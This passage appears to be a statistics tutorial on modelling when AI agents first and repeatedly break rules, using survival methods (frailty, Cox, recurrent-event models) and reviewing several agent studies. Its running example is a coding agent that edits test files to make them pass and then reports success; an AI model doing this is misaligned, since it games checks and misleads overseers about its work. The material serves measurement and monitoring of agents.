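| Only tasks with estimated human times | Too few data | 0 of 6 |

An earlier analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría implies similar averages. In that analysis, the horizon for four successes in four runs was 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon in TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1. Zhao calculates that these ratios correspond to 1/k values of 0.61 and 0.63.

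The last two rows of the table cast the most doubt on the finding. Across all the TH1.1 models that Zhao could analyse, the median 1/k was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. The median for all tasks is lower than the median for either group alone. This suggests that some of the apparent rise comes from combining two kinds of task whose human times mean different things, although the median for estimated times covers fewer models. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations, without settling on either.

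### What the estimate takes for granted

The method works only if runs of the same task are independent given the task's difficulty. Runs launched together may, for instance, all fail because of the same server fault. Such shared failures make tasks seem more different than they are and push the estimate towards a rising hazard. Pairing runs from different batches avoids most of this problem, which is why the TH1.0 result is the stronger one. In TH1.1, for the frontier model most sensitive to this problem, a correlation of 0.26 between runs after accounting for task difficulty would be enough to return the estimate to a constant hazard. Zhao's test for such a correlation has little power, detecting a correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

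The set of tasks must not depend on how the agents performed. In one of Zhao's examples, dropping tasks that seem uninformative because every model or no model solves them raises the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 1 to 1.69, which makes a constant hazard look like a falling one.

Random errors in human times work against Zhao's conclusion. They flatten the single-run curve and widen the shift, so the true 1/k would be lower than the estimate. Not every kind of error has this effect, and the data do not show which kind METR's times contain.

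The method also assumes that the single-run curve is log-logistic. It does not require a Weibull hazard, because Zhao proves that a shift below 1 rules out a constant or steadily falling hazard of any form. But the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes departs from the log-logistic shape, and their more flexible curves predicted held-out results better. Restricting the analysis to tasks of at least 8 minutes hardly changed Zhao's results, but that range still includes part of the flat region.

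Even if all of this holds, k describes what happens during a run only if a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. The data can't test this assumption, because no task appears at two lengths. Without it, a k above 1 means only that the chance of failure grows more than proportionally with the time a human needs for the task. An agent whose hazard is constant within every run could still produce this result if METR's longer tasks are harder per minute.

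### What event times add

An agent log with a labelled first violation lets analysts study the beginning of a long task directly, without using a short task as a stand-in. If the agent first breaks the rule at step 37, the log also shows that it completed the previous 36 steps of that task without a violation.

Logs can remove the frailty problem when combined with repeated runs, but not by themselves. Economists studied the same question using spells, such as several periods of unemployment for one person. Honoré (1993), in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells*, proved that repeated spells can separate a changing hazard from differences between people without restrictive assumptions about how those differences are distributed. Zhao's method needs stronger assumptions because METR's data lack the failure times that logs record and show only whether two runs both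 lasted to the end of a task.

#### Shared-frailty models

A shared-frailty model gives all runs of a task the same multiplier Z and assumes the runs are otherwise independent. *A tutorial on frailty models* (Balan and Putter, 2020) shows how such a model accounts for event times that tend to be similar within a group. The analyst estimates the shape of h₀ and the spread of Z together. The estimated spread is large when some tasks produce violations in run after run and others produce none.

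With gamma frailties, the best guess at a task's multiplier has a simple form:

(1/v + violations on the task) / (1/v + cumulative hazard over all its runs)

The cumulative hazard is the number of violations expected on an average task with the same exposure. Suppose v = 1 and h₀ is constant at 1% per step. If five runs of one task all reach step 100 without a violation, its multiplier is (1 + 0)/(1 + 5), or 0.17. If five runs of another task end in violations after 20 steps on average, its multiplier is (1 + 5)/(1 + 1), or 3. The 1/v terms pull both estimates towards 1, which limits the effect of a single lucky or unlucky run.

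The results can depend on the assumed distribution of Z. According to *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, a gamma frailty makes late events within a group more strongly correlated than early ones, while a positive stable frailty, another standard choice, does the reverse. It is worth fitting both to see whether k changes.

#### Stratifying by task

A stratified analysis gives every task its own hazard level and compares runs only with other runs of the same task, so it needs no assumption about how Z varies.

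Suppose the ten coding runs were five attempts at each of two programs, and all five violations came from the first program. The second program's five runs then contain no violations in 400 steps. They help estimate that program's level of risk, but not how the hazard changes over a run. The Weibull shape is 1.87 when fitted to the first program alone and 1.53 when fitted to all ten runs, so pooling hid part of the rise in the hazard. The interval for the first program's shape still runs from about 0.9 to 4, so the evidence for a rising hazard remains weak.

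Stratifying works badly when each task has only one or two runs. With a separate scale for every task, the Weibull model can fit the few violation times in each task too closely, which pushes the estimate of k too high. A shared-frailty model is safer because it estimates one spread across tasks instead of a separate scale for each.

#### Rerunning one task

The simplest solution is to run one task a few hundred times. Differences between tasks then cannot distort the estimated hazard, but the result applies only to that task. With the same budget, it is usually better to run a handful of quite different tasks many times each.

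Runs of the same task can still differ in risk. An agent that happens to misread the rule at step 2 may have a high risk of violating it for the rest of the run, while one that reads it correctly may have almost none. The hazard across all runs will fall as the high-risk runs have their first violation and drop out. Because each run has only one first violation, rerunning the task cannot distinguish this decline from a hazard that falls within each run.

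### Probing at fixed depths

All these methods correct for the runs that drop out. Researchers can instead design the experiment so that no runs drop out. They bring every run to a chosen turn, whatever has happened before, and then give the agent the same opportunity to break the rule.

In the two-group example at the start of this section, the hazard from the logs falls to 0.47% at step 51. If the researchers could bring every run to step 51 with a clean history and test it there, half the runs would still be on risky tasks. They would find violations in 2.55% of runs, the same as at step 1, and correctly conclude that the risk had not changed.

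*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in this way. Each agent investigated a simulated server fault and, at its second turn, read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a long report on the incident, which gave the agent a chance to break every rule at once. A script checked the report. There were 4,416 trials, generally 30 for each combination of model, condition and depth.

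The paper's headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. These figures come from one model, Mistral Large 3, tested without extra tool descriptions, and the prohibition figures cover a single prohibition. The table gives that model's compliance with four of the rules.

| Turn | No bullet points | No code blocks | No first person | Include incident number |
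|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 53% | 97% | 100% |

The decline for bullet points is too large to be chance. With 30 trials, the 95% intervals for the rate of following the rule are 56% to 86% at turn 5 and 19% to 51% at turn 16. Selection cannot explain the decline, because every trial used the same scenario and none ended early for breaking a rule. The decline is therefore good evidence that this model follows this rule less well later in a conversation.

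The evidence for the general claim about prohibitions and requirements is weaker. Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points in later turns, but Nemotron 120B showed no steady trend after turn 10, and Gemma 4 31B complied almost perfectly throughout. Even at turn 5, fewer than half of Qwen's reports ended with the tag required in every response. All trials used one scripted scenario, and none tested whether compliance with rules about passwords or customer data decays in the same way.

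These compliance rates are also not hazards, because the 80% of reports with bullet points at turn 25 include many from agents that had used bullet points before. Those earlier bullet points were still in the conversation for the model to imitate. Gamage acknowledges this problem and suggests repeating the test with an artificially clean history.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this for a different kind of error in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their task was the same at every turn. The model received a list of words, each with a number. At each turn it was given one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so every run continued to the end, including those with early mistakes.

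Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, and their accuracy per turn then declined. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer history lowered accuracy by itself. Errors in the history lowered it further, except in models that reasoned before answering.

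An agent that has not yet broken a rule has no violations in its history, so the condition with a clean history is the relevant one for first violations. In that condition, the largest models without reasoning (more than 200 billion parameters) were close to perfect even at turn 100. Their hazard of a first error was therefore low and roughly flat over those turns, although their overall error rate could still climb once the history contained mistakes. The hazard of a first error rose only for the smaller models.

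The errors in this experiment are arithmetic mistakes, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the same design would work for rule violations. Researchers could take a real task, write a violation-free history up to step 10, 50 or 200, and run the agent many times from each point. Zhao recommends a similar experiment for task failure, with repeated runs on progressively longer portions of the same task.

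## Adding covariates that change during a run

A hazard can rise because the agent's situation gets worse, even if the length of the run has no effect of its own. For example, a coding agent may be much more likely to edit a test after several failed repairs, and more runs will have reached that point by step 80 than by step 10. An agent whose repairs are going well may be no more likely to edit a test at step 80 than at step 10. A regression can separate the effect of the agent's situation from the effect of run length if the logs record how each run's circumstances changed. Statisticians call the measured circumstances covariates, and those that change during a run are time-varying covariates.

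Suppose the logs of the ten coding runs also show when each repair failed, and the developer calls a run stuck once three repairs have failed. Run 2 gets stuck at step 20, Run 6 at step 30, Run 4 at step 40, Run 8 at step 50 and Run 9 at step 70. The other five runs never get stuck.

### The start–stop layout

The usual layout starts a new row whenever a covariate changes. Each row covers the steps after its start, up to and including its stop.

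| Run | Start | Stop | Stuck | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 8 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The ten runs need 15 rows. Run 2's third repair fails during step 20, so the run counts as stuck from step 21. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026) explain in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model* that splitting a run into several rows does not count it twice, because only one of its rows applies at any time.

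### The Cox model through one risk set

The Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the covariates:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × x(t))

Here x(t) is 1 if the run is stuck at step t and 0 otherwise, and h₀(t) is the hazard of a run that is not stuck. The hazard ratio θ = exp(β) is the hazard of a stuck run divided by the hazard of a run that is not stuck at the same step.

Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, showed how to estimate β without knowing h₀. For each violation, the analyst calculates the probability that it would happen in the run where it did, rather than in another run at risk at that time. Therneau and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which higher-risk subjects hold more tickets.

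At step 55, seven of the coding runs are at risk, and Runs 4, 6 and 8 are stuck. Each stuck run holds θ tickets and each of the other four holds one. The probability that the violation falls on Run 4 is

h₀(55) × θ / (h₀(55) × (3θ + 4)) = θ / (3θ + 4)

The baseline hazard cancels. If being stuck made no difference, the probability would be 1/7, or 14%. If it quadrupled the hazard, the probability would be 25%.

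Multiplying these probabilities over all the violations gives the partial likelihood.

| Step | Runs at risk | Stuck runs | Run with the violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | None | 1 (not stuck) | 1/10 |
| 35 | 9 | 2, 6 | 2 (stuck) | θ/(2θ + 7) |
| 55 | 7 | 4, 6, 8 | 4 (stuck) | θ/(3θ + 4) |
| 75 | 5 | 6, 8, 9 | 6 (stuck) | θ/(3θ + 2) |
| 90 | 4 | 8, 9 | 7 (not stuck) | 1/(2θ + 2) |

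The product is largest at θ = 4.35, so a stuck run's hazard is an estimated 4.35 times that of a run that isn't stuck. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.4 to 46, because there are only five violations. The violation at step 10 doesn't affect the estimate, because no run was stuck then.

### Why the coefficients cannot show a rising hazard

Because h₀ cancels, the Cox coefficient does not show whether the hazard is flat or rising. Suppose the five violations had come at steps 2, 5, 10, 20 and 80, with the same runs at risk and the same runs stuck at each violation. The hazard would then fall steeply over the run, but the estimate of θ would still be 4.35.

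In Cox's own example, half of 42 leukaemia patients received a drug and half served as controls, and the hazard of relapse was 5.2 times as high among the controls. This ratio also does not show whether relapse became more or less likely over time. Cox then fitted a Weibull model to the same data, in which a shape parameter above 1 means that the hazard rises over time. The estimated shape was 1.3, which was just significantly different from 1.

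To learn the shape from a Cox model, the analyst has to go back and estimate the baseline. A common method, the Breslow estimator, divides the number of violations at each step by the number of tickets:

ĥ₀(t) = d(t) / Σ exp(β × x(t)), summed over the runs at risk

At step 55 this gives 1/17.05, or 5.9%, compared with 1/7, or 14.3%, when the analyst ignores which runs are stuck.

| | Steps 1–50 | Steps 51–100 |
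|---|---|---|
| Share of exposure in stuck runs | 10% | 48% |
| Cumulative hazard, ignoring the covariate | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Cumulative baseline hazard | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The hazard nearly triples from the first half of the budget to the second, but the baseline hazard rises by only about a third. In this invented data, most of the apparent effect of a long run comes from runs getting stuck. If that held in a larger sample, making the agent ask for help after three failed repairs would help more than shortening its runs.

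Long runs can still be risky when the baseline hazard is flat, because more runs get stuck as time passes. A developer forecasting the risk of a 200-step run therefore needs the overall hazard, or a forecast of how many runs will get stuck and when.

### Regression with one row per step

An alternative is to use the 665-row table from earlier, add a column for whether the run is stuck, and fit a regression for the yes-or-no outcome in each row. The logistic version is

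ln(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α(t) + β × x(t)

Singer and Willett (1993) used the careers of 3,941 special educators to show that standard logistic regression software can fit such a model.

The analyst chooses the form of α(t). Giving every step its own value makes the baseline as flexible as in a Cox model, but needs far more data than ten runs provide. UCLA OARC's *Applied Longitudinal Data Analysis*, which provides worked code for Singer and Willett's textbook, starts with a constant hazard, then adds a linear term, then higher powers of time. For agent logs, the useful comparison is between a constant and a single trend term, because the trend's coefficient measures how fast the hazard rises or falls after adjusting for the covariates.

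With the complementary log-log link from the section on Weibull models, the regression becomes

ln(−ln(1 − h(t))) = a + b × ln t + β × x(t)

where b is approximately k − 1. For the coding runs, b is 0.52 without the stuck column and 0.06 with it, so the estimated shape k falls from about 1.5 to about 1.1. The interval for the second b runs from −1.3 to 1.4, so these data could not rule out a strong trend in either direction.

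The logistic link gives an odds ratio and the complementary log-log link gives a hazard ratio, but the two ratios are almost equal when the hazard per step is small. *Logistic regression in survival analysis* (1985) reports that when event times are grouped into intervals, logistic regression often gives estimates close to those from a proportional hazards model.

The regression with one row per step also needs no adjustment for tied events. The Cox model was designed for continuous time, in which no two events coincide. For tied events, Cox's exact formula compares the group that had the event with every other group of the same size from those at risk. Three of the leukaemia patients relapsed in week 6, when 33 were at risk, so that week alone involves 5,456 possible groups. Software usually approximates this formula, but the approximations get worse as ties become more common. In a test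 with thousands of runs, hundreds may have a violation at the same step.

### Context length and step number

Context length, the amount of text the model reads at each step, is an obvious possible cause of a rising hazard. This explanation is hard to test because context length usually grows with the step number.

Suppose every run starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step. At step 55, all seven runs at risk have 60,000 tokens, so the Cox model assigns them equal hazards. The probability that the violation falls on Run 4 is then 1/7 whatever the true effect of context length, so the model cannot estimate that effect.

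If runs start at different lengths cᵢ but grow at the same rate g, the growth still cancels:

exp(β(cᵢ + gt)) / Σ exp(β(cⱼ + gt)) = exp(βcᵢ) / Σ exp(βcⱼ)

Therneau and colleagues derive this cancellation for patients' ages, which all increase at the same rate. When growth in context length cancels in the same way, the estimated β reflects only the effect of a longer starting prompt. Using the logarithm of context length would prevent the exact cancellation, but the estimate would then depend on the assumption that the logarithm is the right scale.

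A regression with a linear time term has the same problem. If the log hazard rises by 0.02 per step, attributing the whole rise to the step number fits the data as well as attributing it to context length, at 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, or to any mixture of the two.

Separating the effects of context length and step count requires runs that have different context lengths at the same step. Some logs contain such runs by chance, for example when one agent prints a 40,000-token error report at step 5 and another does not. Many agents also have software that summarises old messages when the context is nearly full. A run's context might then drop from 150,000 tokens to 20,000 at step 80 while the step count keeps rising. If the hazard dropped at the same moment, that would suggest context length affects it.

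But both kinds of variation have other causes or effects. An agent that prints long error reports may be struggling with its task, and a summary may omit the rule or restate it more prominently. For more convincing evidence, the developer can add irrelevant text to randomly chosen runs or summarise the history at randomly chosen steps.

A strong correlation between step number and context length makes their coefficients less precise, even if the correlation isn't perfect. If their correlation across the rows of the table is r, the variance of each coefficient is about 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.95, the analyst needs about ten times as many violations for the same precision.

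### Covariates that give away the outcome

Therneau and colleagues' basic rule is that a covariate may depend on the past in any way but must not use the future. This rule is easy to break with agent logs because the analyst already has the whole transcript.

The smallest breach is to use a covariate's value from the same step as the violation. If the coding agent rewrites a test's expected value at step 37, the tests pass at that step. An analyst who records "tests passing" as of the end of step 37 will find that it predicts violations, although the violation caused it. Using the value from the end of step 36 avoids this. Therneau and colleagues show how much one tie can matter with an invented data set of seven patients, in which one patient develops diabetes at the exact time another dies. The coefficient is 0.24 if the diabetes is counted from just after that death, and 0.07 if it is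 counted at the death itself.

A covariate can also come before the violation and still be part of it. An agent that is about to edit a test file will usually open it first, so "has opened a test file" would have a very high hazard ratio. The covariate could be useful for a monitor, but it does not explain why the agent breaks the rule. Therneau and colleagues give the medical example of a covariate for having "called the family for a final visit". They routinely repeat an analysis with key covariates delayed by one or two weeks and investigate any large change in the results.

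For agents, the delay can be a number of steps. If a run counts as stuck only ten steps after its third failed repair, the hazard ratio for the coding runs rises from 4.35 to 8.1. With a delay of 20 steps, it falls to 1.4. Perhaps being stuck matters only for the next 20 steps or so, but with only five violations, moving one or two between groups is enough to cause changes this large.

#### Totals over the whole run

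The most damaging mistake is to summarise a covariate over the entire run. Suppose every coding run has exactly one failed tool call per ten steps, whatever its risk. Run 1 leaves the analysis at step 10 with one failure, and Runs 8 to 10 reach the budget with ten each. At every violation, the violating run has the lowest final total among the runs at risk, so a Cox model would estimate that failed calls are infinitely protective. With running totals, all the runs at risk would have the same number of failures at each step, and the model would find no effect.

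Therneau and colleagues describe this mistake in an analysis of breast cancer chemotherapy published in 1981. The analysis grouped patients by how much of their planned dose they eventually received. Patients who died early could not complete the treatment, so a low dose seemed to cause early death. The result could persuade doctors to delay necessary dose reductions, and Therneau and colleagues write that it harmed patients.

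Dividing by the time observed does not remove the bias. A later analysis divided each patient's dose by the dose planned up to their last treatment, and the bias reversed. Doctors tended to reduce doses in later cycles, so patients who lived longer had lower ratios. The average number of failed calls per step would be biased in the same way if failures bunch near the beginning or end of a run.

A random label can appear to have a large effect if long survivors have more chances to receive it. Therneau and colleagues took real data on lung cancer patients and randomly labeled some of them "responders", giving each patient a 5% chance of receiving the label at each monthly visit. The hazards of responders and non-responders appeared to differ by a factor of 1.9, with a p-value below 0.001.

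### Effects that change during the run

A basic Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning the hazard ratio stays the same throughout the run. But a reminder of the rule in the first message might halve the hazard for 20 steps and have no effect afterwards. The model would estimate an average ratio somewhere between 0.5 and 1, depending on how many violations came early, and that average would be wrong for most steps.

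The standard check for a constant hazard ratio uses Schoenfeld residuals, which should show no trend over time if the ratio is constant. Each time a run breaks the rule, the residual is that run's covariate value minus the average over the risk set, with each run weighted by its estimated hazard. For example, suppose the covariate is 1 for stuck runs and 0 for the rest. At step 55, a stuck run breaks the rule and stuck runs hold 77% of the total weight, so the residual is 1 − 0.77, or 0.23.

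For the coding runs, the residuals are 0 at step 10, then 0.45, 0.23, 0.13 and −0.81. They decline after step 35, which would fit an effect that weakens later in the run, but the low final value comes from Run 7 alone. With so few violations, the check could miss even a large change, so a non-significant result would not be good evidence that the ratio is constant.

In Therneau and colleagues' example of 137 lung cancer patients, a score of how well patients could function at the start strongly predicted death in the first three months but had almost no effect after that. They suggest that the score may have gone out of date. Another possibility is that the frailest patients had already died, since only 4% of those remaining at 200 days had started with a score of 40 or less, compared with 28% of all patients. The same two explanations would apply to any covariate measured at the first step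 of an agent's run.

If a covariate's effect changes during a run, the analyst can fit separate coefficients for early and late steps, or add the product of the covariate and the current step number. Using the run's final step number in that product would break the rule against using future information, because a large final number shows that the run survived for many steps.

### Accelerated failure time models

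Accelerated failure time models describe a covariate's effect as stretching or shrinking time. If a covariate has an acceleration factor of A, then

S(t) = S₀(t / A)

With A = 0.5, a run's survival probability at step 50 is what it would otherwise have been at step 100. For a Weibull hazard, this is the same as multiplying the hazard by A⁻ᵏ, so A = 0.5 and k = 2 give a hazard ratio of 4. Cox pointed out that data with a Weibull shape cannot be used to tell the two descriptions apart. With a log-normal or log-logistic curve, the hazard ratio changes over time.

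These models specify the whole survival curve, which makes prediction easy. In their standard form, however, they take only one value per covariate for each run, so the analyst has to reduce anything that changes during the run to a single number. A whole-run total is an easy choice for that number.

### Drift in adversarial conversations

*Time-To-Inconsistency* compared Cox and accelerated failure time models on 36,951 turns of adversarial conversation. In each conversation, a simulated user pressed one of nine language models for up to eight turns to abandon a correct answer. The event was the model's first incorrect answer.

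The researchers measured how much the user's wording changed, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Abrupt drift is the distance between the embeddings of a message and the one before it. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances so far.

Abrupt drift raised the hazard, with a ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o and an acceleration factor of about 0.15. Cumulative drift seemed protective, with hazard ratios below 1. In the accelerated failure time model, it lengthened conversations by an estimated factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the language model. The paper concludes that sudden changes are catastrophic and gradual ones make a model more robust.

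The protective effect in the accelerated failure time model could come from using whole-run totals, since the formula has only one value of each drift measure per conversation. Suppose the wording changes by 0.5 from each turn to the next in every conversation, so drift is unrelated to failure. A conversation that fails at turn 3 ends with a cumulative drift of 1.0, and one that lasts all eight turns ends with 3.5. If the model uses these final values, drift will appear to prolong conversations.

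This cannot explain the Cox result, because the Cox model used turn-by-turn values and so compared conversations at the same turn. But cumulative drift includes the latest change, and at the second turn the two measures are identical. With both in the regression, the effect of a sudden change is the product of their hazard ratios. If the ratio for cumulative drift were 0.5, for example, the net ratio for a sudden change would be 4.7 × 0.5, or about 2.4. The contrast between "catastrophic" and "protective" therefore comes partly from the overlap between the measures. The paper also contradicts its claim that cumulative drift is protective, since it describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk and gives them a median survival of only 4.2 turns.

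Neither measure captures a change of topic in the usual sense. The appendix shows that the simulated user drew on eight message templates, such as "Are you sure?" and a message proposing a specific wrong answer. A switch from the first to the second counts as drift, but the wrong answer, rather than the drift, may mislead the language model. The regressions adjust for message length, language model, subject and difficulty, but not for the template.

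#### Suspiciously accurate forecasts

The paper favors accelerated failure time models mainly because their forecasts were more accurate. It measures forecast error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Averaged over the turns, the error was 0.180 for the Weibull model and 0.344 for the basic Cox model.

The scores at turn 8, the last turn, cast doubt on this comparison. In the paper's monitoring experiment, 52 of the 140 test conversations never failed. Predicting a 37% chance of survival for every conversation would score 0.23, and predicting 50% would score 0.25. The Cox model scored 0.446, worse than either. The log-normal accelerated failure time model scored 0.000, which requires predicting almost perfectly which conversations would survive.

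Whole-conversation totals could supply that knowledge, because they reveal how long each conversation lasted. The scoring may instead have counted conversations that reached the limit as failures at turn 8. A model that gave every conversation zero chance of surviving past turn 8 would then score perfectly. In either case, the score is not evidence that the model can forecast failures.

The Cox model's poor score may also be weak evidence about the accuracy of its hazard ratios. *Cox regression model*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, notes that the model is only partially specified, which makes it extremely difficult to use for predicting survival times. A forecast needs an estimate of the baseline hazard and, when covariates change over time, their future values.

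The Schoenfeld test gave p-values of 0.032 and 0.021 for abrupt drift in the two Cox models, so the effect of abrupt drift probably changes over the conversation. The paper treats the accelerated failure time results as a check that does not depend on proportional hazards, but the selected Weibull version also assumes them.

### Answer leaks in search agents

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a time-varying Cox model to agents' turns. The event is the agent's first correct answer, so a hazard ratio above 1 means the agent reaches a correct answer sooner.

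The agent, Tongyi Deep Research, searched the web while answering questions from six medical benchmarks. Some web pages contain the benchmark questions, and some also contain the answers. The analysis used three covariates that each change from 0 to 1 when a leak occurs and then stay at 1. The first changes when a search result points to a benchmark's data or a site known to host exam questions, the second when the agent visits a page that contains the question but not the answer, and the third when it visits a page that contains both.

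| Benchmark | Benchmark link | Question only | Question and answer (95% interval) | Turns with an answer leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.78 | 2.21 (1.54–3.18) | 56 |
| MedMCQA | 0.62 | 0.72 | 2.27 (2.03–2.53) | 769 |
| MedQA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 4.21 (2.89–6.13) | 39 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.85 | 2.99 | 2.49 (1.53–4.05) | 25 |
| HLE-149 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 8.92 (2.46–32.35) | 5 |
| Medbullets | 0.78 | 1.10 | 2.20 (0.99–4.86) | 10 |

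Finding the answer raised the hazard of a correct response on every benchmark, although the interval for Medbullets just includes 1. The largest hazard ratio, 8.92, comes from only five turns with a leak, so it isn't good evidence that leaks matter more on that benchmark.

Links to benchmarks had hazard ratios below 1 on five of the six benchmarks. An agent may be more likely to come across such links when a question is hard and its other searches are failing. The Cox model had no covariate for difficulty, so these ratios don't show that the links made the agent worse. Similarly, in an analysis of violations, reminders of a rule could appear to cause violations if they went mainly to agents that were already struggling.

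The timing of a leak within a turn also matters, because the agent reasons and acts before it receives the web page. A leak therefore cannot affect its answer until the next turn. On MedQA, the agent's answer was correct in 8% of turns with an answer leak and in 90% of the turns that followed. Coding the leak as present during its own turn would include a turn in which it could not yet have helped, which would lower the estimated ratio. Wang and colleagues define the covariate as whether a leak has occurred "by turn t", which doesn't make clear whether a leak during turn t counts.

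The jump from 8% to 90% also suggests that most of the effect comes right after the leak. A single hazard ratio averages this effect with those of all later turns, when the only runs still at risk are those where the agent didn't use the answer immediately. A separate covariate for the first turn after a leak would measure the immediate effect directly. Many event times are also tied, since MedQA has 1,273 questions and the agent took fewer than seven turns on average, so a regression with one row per turn would have suited the data well.

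In a second analysis, Wang and colleagues made the answer leak the event and used the question leak as the covariate. The hazard ratios were between 2.50 and 6.74 on four benchmarks. On HLE-149, the ratio was 2.12, with a very wide interval. They suggest that finding the question makes the agent more likely to find the answer. But a page with the question may just be an early sign that the agent's searches are close to pages with the answer. Repeating the analysis with the question leak delayed by a few turns would help show whether it predicts anything beyond the next search.

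## Analysing several violations in one run

An analysis of first violations ignores everything an agent does after it first breaks the rule, which can be most of the evidence. *Modelling recurrent events* (Amorim and Cai, 2015) describes a trial of 85 bladder cancer patients with 130 tumour recurrences. Of these, 47 were first recurrences, so a first-event analysis would discard the other 83, or 64%.

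Repeated violations are worth modelling when each one does further harm, as when an agent deletes several emails without approval. Modelling them also helps a developer decide whether to stop a run after its first violation, because the benefit of stopping depends on how many more would follow. It is less useful if one violation does nearly all the harm, as with leaking a password, or if very few runs contain a second.

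### One event or three

Suppose the five coding runs that broke the rule continued to step 100. Run 1, which first broke it at step 10, broke it again at steps 12, 13 and 70. The other four had no further violations. The ten runs now contain 8 violations in 900 steps.

At step 10 of Run 1, the agent changed the expected value in a test. The test still failed, so the agent edited it again at steps 12 and 13 until it passed. At step 70 it edited a different test file. The developer's definition counts every tool call that tries to change a test file, so the first three edits are three violations. But they came from one decision to make one test pass, which is a reason to count them as a single event.

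| | Rate in steps 1–50 | Rate in steps 51–100 | Shape k |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violations only | 0.46% | 1.30% | 1.53 |
| All eight violations | 0.82% | 0.98% | 0.97 |
| Steps 10, 12 and 13 as one event | 0.41% | 0.98% | 1.38 |

The first row is the earlier Weibull fit, and the other two use a power-law process, which keeps runs under observation after a violation. The rate looks almost flat if the three edits count separately and appears to rise if they count as one violation. Ten runs are too few to establish either pattern, but how violations are counted can also change the conclusion in a larger data set.

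An analyst can group violations by time, for example by counting any violation within five steps of the last one as part of the same event. No new event can then begin in the five steps after a violation, so those steps should not count as exposure. The same issue arises in Amorim and Cai's data on respiratory infections, because a child who is still ill cannot start a new infection.

The other way is to group by cause. Wang and colleagues record a fault and its consequences as one episode, and start a second episode only for a causally independent fault. The edit at step 70 would then be a new event if the agent made it for a different reason. Grouping by cause fits the coding example better, but the labeller has to use more judgement.

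The developer should fix the grouping rule in advance, just as it fixes the definition of a violation. Grouping hides how often one violation leads straight to another, so the results should include the average number of violations per event. The coding runs had 8 violations in 6 events, an average of 1.3.

### The mean cumulative function

The mean cumulative function M(t) is the average number of violations per run up to step t. ReliaWiki's *Mean cumulative function for recurrence data* describes each unit's history as a staircase that goes up by one at every event, and the function is the average of these staircases. If d(s) is the number of violations at step s and r(s) is the number of runs under observation, the estimate is

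M̂(t) = Σ d(s) / r(s), summed over steps s up to t

This looks like the Nelson–Aalen estimator, but here a run stays in the denominator after a violation.

| Step | Runs under observation | M̂, three separate events | M̂, one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 35 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 55 | 9 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
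| 75 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

As with the Nelson–Aalen plot, an upward bend means the rate is rising. Engineers use the same plot to see whether machines need more repairs as they age. With three separate events, the coding agent's function grows by 0.40 in the first 50 steps and 0.49 in the next 50, so it is nearly straight. With one event, it grows by 0.20 and then 0.49, so it clearly bends upward.

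The standard error has to account for violations clustering within runs. If the eight violations were independent, the average of 0.8 per run would have a standard error of 0.28. It is 0.39 when calculated from the variation between the ten runs' totals, because half the violations came from Run 1.

### Runs that end because of a violation

A run may end as soon as the agent breaks the rule. A monitor may stop the run, or the violation may achieve the agent's goal, as when the agent edits a test to make it pass and then reports success.

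If a monitor had stopped each of the five runs with violations at its first one, the ten runs would have had 5 violations, or 0.5 per run. Removing the stopped runs from the denominator, as if they were censored, would give M̂(100) = 0.80. That estimates how many violations runs would have if nothing ended them and earlier violations did not affect later risk. To predict the number of violations with the monitor in place, the developer can keep stopped runs in the denominator and count no further violations for them. Runs that finish cleanly can be kept in the same way. The table removed them, which is why its M̂(100) was 0.89 although the ten runs averaged 0.8 violations.

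When only some violations end a run, the runs that continue are a selected group. Suppose the violation is editing a test, and the agent finishes whenever the edited test passes. A second violation can then occur only in runs where the first edit didn't make the test pass, and in those runs the agent still has a reason to cheat. A high rate of second violations would therefore not show that one violation makes an agent more willing to commit another.

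### Five models on the same rows

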